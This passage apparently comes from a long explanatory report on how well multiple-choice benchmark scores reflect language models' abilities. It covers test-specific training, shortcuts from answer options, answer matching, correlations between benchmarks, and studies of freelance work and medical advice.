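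Gamayun's developers then generated multiple-choice questions only from documents already in the pre-training data, to teach the format without adding new facts. NVIDIA's legal data is harder to classify. It includes 5.4 million summaries of court cases, which could teach a model about law, but also template questions about whether the parties to a lawsuit come from different states. The legal data as a whole raised a model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, from 64.6% to 74.7%. NVIDIA reports only the combined gain, so it is unclear how much came from learning law and how much from practising particular tasks.

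A developer could test the model in another format, or on legal work that resembles none of the practice questions, to find out whether the training taught it something about law or mostly how to take the test. If the gain persists, the model has probably learned something about law.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose that model A knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test and always picks the right letter when it knows the answer. Model B knows 80%, but has seen few lettered questions and turns its knowledge into the right letter only three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, both guess blindly. If *k* is the share of answers a model knows and *f* is how often it uses that knowledge successfully, its expected accuracy is

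*kf* + (1 − *kf*) × 0.25.

Both models have *kf* = 0.60, so both score 70%. If equal preparation teaches them to use the format perfectly without adding knowledge, *f* becomes 1 for both.

| Model | Answers known | Score before | Score after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 85% |

A launch table would show a tie, which would be accurate for a customer using the models as they are on multiple-choice questions. B would be the better choice for someone planning to train a model further or ask it questions without options. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend preparing models equally before testing to judge their potential, and testing them directly to judge how well they work as released.

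### Is all training preparation for some task?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call test-task training "acceptable–or, at least, unavoidable" and compare it to athletes training at altitude. Runners who had done so were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organisers responded by letting everyone do it. Developers want models to answer questions, and predicting the next word on ordinary web pages teaches that only indirectly. Practice with questions and answers can make a model more useful as well as raise its score.

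*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) takes a harsher view. It treats a ranking over many tests as an election in which the models are candidates and the tests are voters, so a developer that deliberately trains on benchmark datasets is manipulating the vote. This definition of manipulation is broad enough to include copied test questions, so the label fits some cases much better than others. Training on a test's answers adds little of use to anyone, while training on a good set of economics problems might help a student who uses the model.

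The altitude comparison is persuasive about the training but less so about the scores, because every runner could train at altitude, while rivals can't match a developer's preparation if its data is secret. Leaving out the affected test doesn't fully solve the problem either. *It's All Training* (2026), a study of small models trained on synthetic text, also reports an average without MMLU because some of its comparison models had trained on MMLU's training questions. But practice with those questions can help on other tests with lettered answers too, as the ARC and HellaSwag results showed.

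NVIDIA has released its practice questions, so other researchers can examine them and use them to prepare competing models. In the company's launch comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 79.1% on MMLU-Pro before post-training, almost ten points above the best of four rival open models, but it came last of the five on WinoGrande and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Nobody can tell how much of the MMLU-Pro lead reflects greater knowledge without giving all five models the same preparation.

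## How answer options help a model score without the tested skill

Practice with multiple-choice questions raises a model's score partly because the options contain information about the answer. A model can use that information to choose the right letter without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Four shortcuts to one answer

Here is an invented algebra question:

> A rectangular garden has a perimeter of 80 metres and an area of 391 square metres. How long is its longer side?
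> (A) 19 m  (B) 21 m  (C) 23 m  (D) 25 m

Two neighbouring sides add up to 40 metres. If the longer side is *L*, the shorter one is 40 − *L*, so *L* × (40 − *L*) = 391. Rearranging gives *L*² − 40*L* + 391 = 0, and the larger solution is *L* = 20 + √(400 − 391) = 23. The answer is C.

A model given the options can skip the quadratic. It can rule out A because the longer side must be more than half of 40. It can then test each remaining option by subtracting it from 40 and multiplying the two numbers: 21 × 19 = 399, 23 × 17 = 391 and 25 × 15 = 375. Only C gives the right area. A model that tries the algebra can also recover from a mistake by picking the nearest option. If it misreads the area as 390, it gets 23.16 metres and chooses 23.

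A model can use some cues without doing any mathematics. Question writers may put the correct option in the same position too often, or make it longer than the others by adding qualifications to ensure it is true. A model that has learned these patterns can gain marks on questions it can't solve.

Working backwards from the answer options is less of a problem than picking the longest option, because it still takes multiplication and an understanding of area and perimeter. But someone measuring a real garden has no list of four lengths to try, so a correct letter is weak evidence that the model could help them.

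### Reasoning with the options in view

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman and colleagues measured how much models gain from seeing the options while they reason. They tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each model answered questions with and without the options. These questions had answers that a program could check, such as numbers and formulas.

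To separate the gain from lucky guessing, they calculated a quantity equivalent to

*E* = *A*ₒₚₜᵢₒₙₛ − (*A*ₒₚₑₙ + (1 − *A*ₒₚₑₙ) / *k*).

The two *A* terms are the model's accuracy with options and without them, and *k* is the number of options. The part in brackets is the accuracy without options plus the usual allowance for blind guessing. For example, a model that scores 50% without options should score 62.5% with four options. If it scores 85% instead, *E* is 22.5 points.

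In the October 2025 version of the paper, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. But o3 can't have gained that much, because it scored 77% without options and had at most 23 points to gain. Nearly every model also beat the score expected from guessing.

Picking the nearest value explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some smaller models, such as Gemma 3 12B, at 86%. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to open-answer performance when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. This suggests that much of the gain came from reasoning about the options rather than from having a list to choose from.

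The gap is probably smaller on many other questions. The program that graded the open answers could have marked correct ones wrong because of their form, and numerical answers are unusually easy to check against a list of options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a smaller gap on GPQA Diamond. It tested 11 leading models on the same questions with and without options, using several language models to judge the open answers. Without options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Blind guessing among four options would raise a score of 51% to about 63%, so it could explain 12 of the 15 points in the average gap and about six of the 14 in the best-score gap.

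The gap also varies between models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots 150 questions about one day's news, with and without five answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini relied more on eliminating wrong answers because it had found less of the relevant information.

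Harder wrong options don't reliably solve the problem. Raman and colleagues found that, after correction for chance, reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models did from MMLU's. The 2026 conference version adds that a model's wrong choice is often misleading about its actual mistake. In the garden question, a model might miscalculate the length as 31 metres and choose D because it was the nearest option, but the letter alone would not show that error.

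### Choosing correctly without the question

A model's choices-only accuracy is its score when the tester hides the question and shows only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports this accuracy for 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on the school science exam ARC, where random guessing would score about 25%.

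The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some models used shallow cues. One chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. The engine was the correct answer, but the hidden question asked which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got the question wrong.

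More often, models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose the wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that high choices-only accuracy isn't always a flaw. A student who sees four energy sources and works out that the question is about renewable energy probably knows something about the subject.

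This evidence depends on the models' explanations, which passed three standard checks but still may not describe how the models really chose. A model that reconstructs a question may also be remembering it. None of the reconstructed questions matched the originals word for word, but a model can remember a question without reproducing its exact wording.

Reasoning for longer helped models surprisingly little when they couldn't see the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found the same on legal exams. Telling a model to reason raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when it saw the question, and from 34.3% to 38.8% when it didn't. The second gain could have been due to chance. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models beat other models by almost 13 points when given only the answer options, but the two groups of models also differed in other ways.

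Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, attribute models' ability to answer from the options alone mostly to contamination. They tested 17 open models that had not been tuned for chat, and one of them, Qwen2-72B, scored 48.8% on MMLU without seeing the questions. Shuffling the options barely changed the results, so position was not the main cue. But Qwen2-72B's score fell to 35.3% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. They suspect that models had memorised particular sets of options.

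Training on test questions can raise a model's choices-only accuracy, which is its accuracy when it sees the answer options but not the question. After Llama 2 7B was trained on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects, its choices-only accuracy rose from 31% to 63% on those subjects, but only from 28% to 37% on 15 others. In further experiments, choices-only accuracy rose with the amount of leaked material, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99.

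These experiments show that contamination can cause high choices-only accuracy, but not how much of it contamination causes in released models. The result from swapping options also fits Balepur and colleagues' explanation that four related options help a model guess the question, since replacing three of them removes that help. The nine-point rise on subjects that Llama 2 had not trained on suggests another cause, since training on other subjects may teach a model what correct options tend to look like.

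Choices-only accuracy also doesn't measure the main shortcut in the garden question. The options of 19, 21, 23 and 25 metres give almost no clue to the answer by themselves, but a model that is also given the perimeter and area can check each length against them. Models can therefore work backwards from the options even on a test where choices-only accuracy is close to chance.

### The BenchMarker audit

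*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 benchmarks for questions with shortcuts, writing errors or copies online. It counted a shortcut only if models picked the correct answer from the options alone and failed to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, models scored 83% from the options alone, but only 6% of the questions had shortcuts under this stricter definition. The share was 9% for MMLU and ranged from 4% to 23% across the 12 benchmarks.

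Some of those questions may have no shortcut at all. The audit uses a majority vote of three models. If all three guessed blindly and independently on a four-option question, at least two would be right about 16% of the time:

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 = 15.6%.

Removing the questions with shortcuts left the order of ten tested models unchanged. Removing those with at least two writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible wrong options, moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random. The first result suggests that shallow cues in the options are a minor problem for ranking models. It doesn't show how much working backwards from the options affects the order, because a model also needs the question to do that.

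BenchMarker also found new faults in MMLU-Pro. It flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of questions (7% in MMLU) and correct options marked as wrong in 22% (10% in MMLU). In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", but an added option is "does not change". These rates are rough because the language models that checked for writing errors were not very accurate. GPT-5 agreed with human labels 81% of the time, and a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed 74% of the time.

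A model can be trained to exploit the added options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct options without seeing the questions. On items it hadn't trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or about 19% and 34% after correction for chance. It had apparently learned to recognise some of the wrong options that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro. Without this training, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a test can contain cues that some models don't use.

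### Medical questions without the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Dolan (2025) describes one of the questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The original answer was "Reassurance", since the condition usually resolves without treatment. A model that knew this should have been able to reject the remaining options.

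All six models did worse on the altered questions. The table gives the results for three of them.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 of 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 of 68 |

The other three lost between 18 and 25 correct answers each, though the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how many. Bedi and colleagues argue that the drops suggest pattern matching, because a model that reasoned through the medicine should have done equally well on both versions.

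But this change also makes the questions harder, as a similar one did in MMLU-CF. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports similar patterns in people and language models. In that study, a model trained specifically for such questions reached 57.7% accuracy when "none of the above" was correct, well below its usual score. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models pick the least bad option instead of judging each one separately. This is sensible on most exams, where one of the listed answers is nearly always right.

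In Raman and colleagues' results, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also seemed cautious about "none of the above", choosing it in 58% of the cases where it was correct and only 6% of those where it was wrong. Bedi and colleagues used the option only as the correct answer, and they didn't report how clinicians would score on the altered questions. Their study is good evidence that some models depend on seeing a familiar answer, but it can't separate poor medical reasoning from reluctance to choose an unusual option. An open-answer version of the same 68 questions would have made the cause clearer.

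### Answer matching

In an open-answer version, the model is given only the question and writes its own answer. These answers are hard to grade because a correct one can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model is given the question, the official answer and the first model's answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the official answer to the garden question is "23 m", the second model should accept "The longer side measures twenty-three metres", and it doesn't need to solve the quadratic to do so.

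To test how well this works, they compared several grading methods on MATH, where a program can check the open answers. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with the official answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the official answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the official answer | 0.72 |
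| Multiple-choice version of the questions | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the official answer graded much better than a very large one without it. Most errors in the multiple-choice results came from questions where the tested model chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself. The low figure therefore means that choosing a letter was a poor guide to whether the model could answer without options, not that the letters were marked incorrectly.

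People then graded open answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Good matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as two graders agreed with each other. On the GPQA Diamond questions that worked without options, scores fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM dropped considerably in the rankings on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies had tuned these rising models for chat, where users expect free-form answers.

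Some smaller changes in rank could be due to chance. The comparison used 126 GPQA Diamond questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. But the researchers marked some changes as statistically significant.

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models and found that answer matching, in which a grader checks a model's free-form reply against a reference answer, was no more expensive than multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then checking each option, and this cost more than running the grader. A bigger obstacle is that many questions, such as "Which of these statements is true?", have no single answer without their options. The researchers kept only questions that were specific enough and had one correct answer, which removed more than half of the data and left a larger share of science and mathematics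 questions. They didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague reply or several answers at once.

Removing options doesn't always lower a score. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a model passed one version and failed the other. Models passed only the open-ended version in ten of these and only the multiple-choice version in six. One case about the neck accounted for six of the ten. The sample is too small to establish which format is easier, and the split could easily be chance, but the results are a reason not to assume that every difference between formats is a benefit from the options.

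### Shortcuts on open-answer problems

A model can still work backwards without answer options if it can guess an answer and check it. In the garden question, it could try 21, 22 and 23 metres until the area came out right.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such shortcuts on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They count a solution as invalid if it reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem was supposed to test with a shortcut that doesn't independently establish the answer. Guessing a formula from memory and checking that it fits one condition would be invalid, but eliminating listed options or testing every possible case would not. This definition is narrower than Raman and colleagues' idea of exploiting a test, so the two studies measure different things.

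The researchers collected 3,528 solutions from 11 models to problems from Humanity's Last Exam and science competitions. A panel of three language models judged the reasoning, and no model judged its own work. The share of credited answers that used invalid shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older and weaker model. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

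These figures depend heavily on the panel. It agreed with experts on 75.4% of a separate set of solutions, while a judge that called every solution valid would have agreed on about 65%. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and flagged 17% of the valid solutions as shortcuts. Only one expert labeled each solution, so it is unclear how often experts would disagree.

Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. That was true of the experts' set, where about 35% of the solutions contained shortcuts, but it needn't be true of every model. If the true share is *p* and the panel's error rates stay the same, it will report

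0.61*p* + 0.17 × (1 − *p*).

The reported rate would be higher than the true rate, *p*, whenever *p* is below about 30%. A reported rate of 21% would correspond to a true rate of only about 9%, while 44% would correspond to about 61%. These figures are illustrations rather than corrected results, because the panel's error rates probably vary: it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The voting rules may also have lowered Gemini's rate. For most models, a solution was flagged if two of three judges agreed, but Gemini was itself on the panel, so both remaining judges had to agree to flag its solutions.

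The definition can also be hard to apply. One of the paper's main examples asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size by taking the sixth root of the product, then tested nearby numbers until it found the six primes. Ren and colleagues call this an invalid shortcut because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it. But every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so multiplying the six primes proves that they are correct. Under the paper's own rule that a conclusive check can be legitimate, the model's solution looks valid.

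Models may search for an answer more often when it is short and easy to check than when it is a formula. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam, but 16% on PHYBench, a difficult physics test whose answers are often formulas. The difference in subject could also explain the gap.

In another experiment, the researchers told three leading models not to use shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and the share of all solutions flagged as shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of problems solved correctly without a flagged shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. About 4.8 of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy therefore came from solutions that the panel considered invalid, and the other 3.4 came from solutions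 it had accepted.

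## Whether multiple-choice scores predict general ability

People who read a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, usually want to know how good the model is at other things. Exam scores are a good guide to this across the full range of models, from weak to strong, but a much poorer one among the few best models, which are often the ones a buyer has to choose between.

### Scores that rise and fall together

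Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the models they have in common, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

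Psychologists found a similar pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and called the shared part *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Models' scores can therefore share a strong common factor even if every model fails at something no test covers.

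Researchers often look for a common factor with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. The next component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If *T* tests have equally spread scores and every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the total variation is

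(1 + (*T* − 1) × *r*) / *T*.

With eight unrelated tests, the share would be one eighth, or 12.5%. With eight tests that all correlate at 0.77, it would be 80%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed the scores of 77 open models on eight tests, most of them multiple-choice, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The first principal component, roughly an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Two more components, which gave extra weight to mathematics and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

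Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict how models would do on other tasks. They assumed that a model's score on a new task follows an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*)).

*S*₁ to *S*₃ are the model's three components, and *α* and the *β* weights are specific to the task. The researchers fitted these numbers to weaker models and checked the predictions on stronger ones. For AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of problems that take a model many steps, results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's scores closely. For some other tasks, the researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up for later models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

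This is good evidence that ordinary test scores can predict performance on more complex work, but only part of it concerns multiple choice. The programming test HumanEval, which is not multiple choice, had a large weight in the predictions for both agent collections. The agent result also depends on very few strong models. On AgentBoard, GPT-4 was the only one held out to test the predictions.

### Epoch AI's general scale

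The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea to place models on one scale. Epoch AI gives each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, and each model an ability *C*. The expected score follows a logistic curve, which can be written as

1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *d*))).

A statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as results from other models connect their tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

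The curve also explains why saturated tests are uninformative. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. A model that improves from 140 to 150 gains 15 percentage points, from 73% to 88%. One that improves from 160 to 170 gains only three, from 95% to 98%, although its ability has risen by the same amount.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, using only tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in that component, slightly ahead of a programming test, which suggests that GPQA Diamond followed the general trend about as well as any other test in the data.

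Epoch AI used newer models and more varied tests than Ruan and colleagues did, so the fall from 80% to half doesn't necessarily mean the common factor has weakened. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores using the scores of the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than it was.

The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it was easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

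Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

Both explanations predict that scores will rise together, but they differ on tasks that no developer has prepared a model for. An exam score should predict performance on those tasks if the deep explanation is right, but not if the contingent one is. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Testing models on unusual tasks would be a better check, but outsiders can't see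 the training data, so they don't know which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Whether different tests measure different skills

Developers often describe some benchmarks as tests of knowledge and others as tests of reasoning. If these are separate abilities, scores on two knowledge tests should agree more closely than scores on a knowledge test and a reasoning test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores often agreed as closely across the two categories as within them. A single ability score for each model also predicted its answers to individual questions about as well as separate scores for knowledge and reasoning.

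A launch table with separate rows for knowledge and reasoning may therefore contain less information than it seems to, because the rows are closer to repeated measurements of one thing than to independent evidence about several.

Desai and colleagues also examined how much of the agreement between tests came from their format. In one analysis, agreement was about twice as strongly associated with sharing a scoring format as with sharing a concept. The clearest division was between tests graded by a language model and all the others, while multiple-choice tests and open questions graded by exact match didn't form clearly separate groups. The result is therefore weak evidence that multiple-choice tests agree partly because they all reward skill at multiple choice. The experiments that gave models equal practice with lettered questions are better evidence that multiple choice is a skill of its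 own.

A test can also measure something other than its name suggests. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias test in commercial launches.

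### Why the correlation can vanish among the best models

Here are eight invented models, with their scores on an exam and the share of practical projects they complete:

| Model | Exam score | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% |
| B | 45% | 4% |
| C | 60% | 7% |
| D | 75% | 12% |
| E | 93% | 33% |
| F | 94% | 20% |
| G | 95% | 41% |
| H | 96% | 26% |

The exam puts 25 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models in the same order as the projects do, and the rank correlation is 0.88. But among the four best models, the exam matches the projects' order for only three of the six pairs, no better than chance, and the rank correlation is 0. Someone who chose H for its exam score would get the third-best model for projects.

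The overall correlation is high because 22 of the 28 pairs include at least one weak model, and almost any test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, where some benchmarks have results for models as far apart as GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

Comparisons among small groups of models give mixed results. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in long conversations in European languages. For the five models that also had GPQA Diamond scores, the conversation and GPQA rankings agreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs (Kendall's τ = 0.40). The Humanity's Last Exam ranking agreed with the conversation ranking on six. Two random rankings of five models would agree on at least seven pairs about a quarter of the time, so neither result is strong evidence of a relationship.

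The figures for GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench Science in OpenAI's September table are slightly more encouraging. Excluding one pair of models that tied on GPQA Diamond, the exam ranked seven of nine pairs in the same order as Terminal-Bench Science's research tasks. But the comparison again covers only five models, and their exam scores were close enough for chance to have changed the order.

Even indexes that combine many tests can disagree about which model is best. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra came first on Epoch AI's index with 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but was five points behind Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. The order also depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A company looking for a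 coding model would do better to use the software scale than the overall index.

A test that closely resembles the job may predict performance much better. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what will happen when a company makes a change. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on changes that real companies had made. Arena votes ordered only 60% of model pairs correctly, compared with 67% for a ranking by price. But the 0.92 correlation falls to 0.73 without two changes at US banks. The check also didn't include a multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't show how well GPQA Diamond would have done.

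### Freelance projects and office work

A model might do well on an exam and badly at a job for several reasons. It may be unable to repeat its score on new questions of the same kind. Even if the score is accurate, the exam may cover only a small part of what people take it to measure. The job may also require a different ability altogether.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people had been paid to do. A model gets credit when evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Leading models score above 90% on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA Diamond, where GPT-6 Astra scored 96%.

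Astra's GPQA Diamond score can be accurate even though the model fails most freelance projects. The projects require abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as following a client's brief, working with files and software for a long time, and noticing mistakes before handing in the work.

The two percentages also can't be compared directly. An exam gives a point for each correct answer, while a project counts only if the finished work is good enough. Suppose each project has ten parts and one bad part ruins it. A model that does each part well 86% of the time will complete 22% of the projects, because 0.86¹⁰ = 0.22. If it improves by only 5.5 points, to 91.5%, it will complete 41%, nearly twice as many.

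Performance on the projects has also improved quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored about sixteen times as high. Over roughly the same period, the best GPQA Diamond score rose from about 93% to 96%, so someone who followed only that exam would have thought progress had nearly stopped. Anthropic published the 2026 comparison to launch the model that ranked first, so independent results would be useful, but bias in its testing is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

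In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In an earlier attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. The tasks and grading have changed since then, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

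The 65% is the average share of rubric points earned, not the share of tasks a model completed to a professional standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even though two of them led Epoch's capabilities index. That index includes many kinds of test besides multiple choice, so changing the format of exam questions would probably not close the gap.

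Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can rise faster than AI's economic effects. Test makers often set the difficulty for comparison with earlier AI rather than with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models for the test. The first two reasons limit what a score measures, but only training for the test can make the score misleading even about how well a model answers the kind of question the test contains.

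General scores and performance on longer tasks have still tended to rise together. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If that relationship still holds, the 16-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would mean slightly more than three doublings, or about a ninefold increase in time horizon.

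### Easy questions asked repeatedly

A model can be capable of a task and still sometimes fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people should find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and 18 models each answered them several times.

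The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but they averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A lower consistency score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a hidden weakness, but it does reflect how serious a small error rate is in practice. At the same 3% error rate, a model would complete a job of 50 easy steps without a mistake only about 22% of the time.

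The single-try scores are therefore accurate, but they measure a model's average success rate, not whether a user can rely on it every time. The exam also measures a different ability from text-only tests such as GPQA Diamond. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with questions about text and symbols.

The results probably exaggerate how often leading models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The exam is better suited to comparing models' reliability than to estimating how often a typical user will see a mistake.

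### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model's knowledge may not help its users. In this randomised trial, 1,298 UK adults each received up to two of ten medical scenarios that someone might face at home. They had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be relevant. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

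| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using the models | No significant difference |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using a model.

The transcripts help to explain the loss. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the models' performance when given the whole scenario. One reason was that people left out important details, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also failed to pick out correct suggestions. The replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right.

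The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

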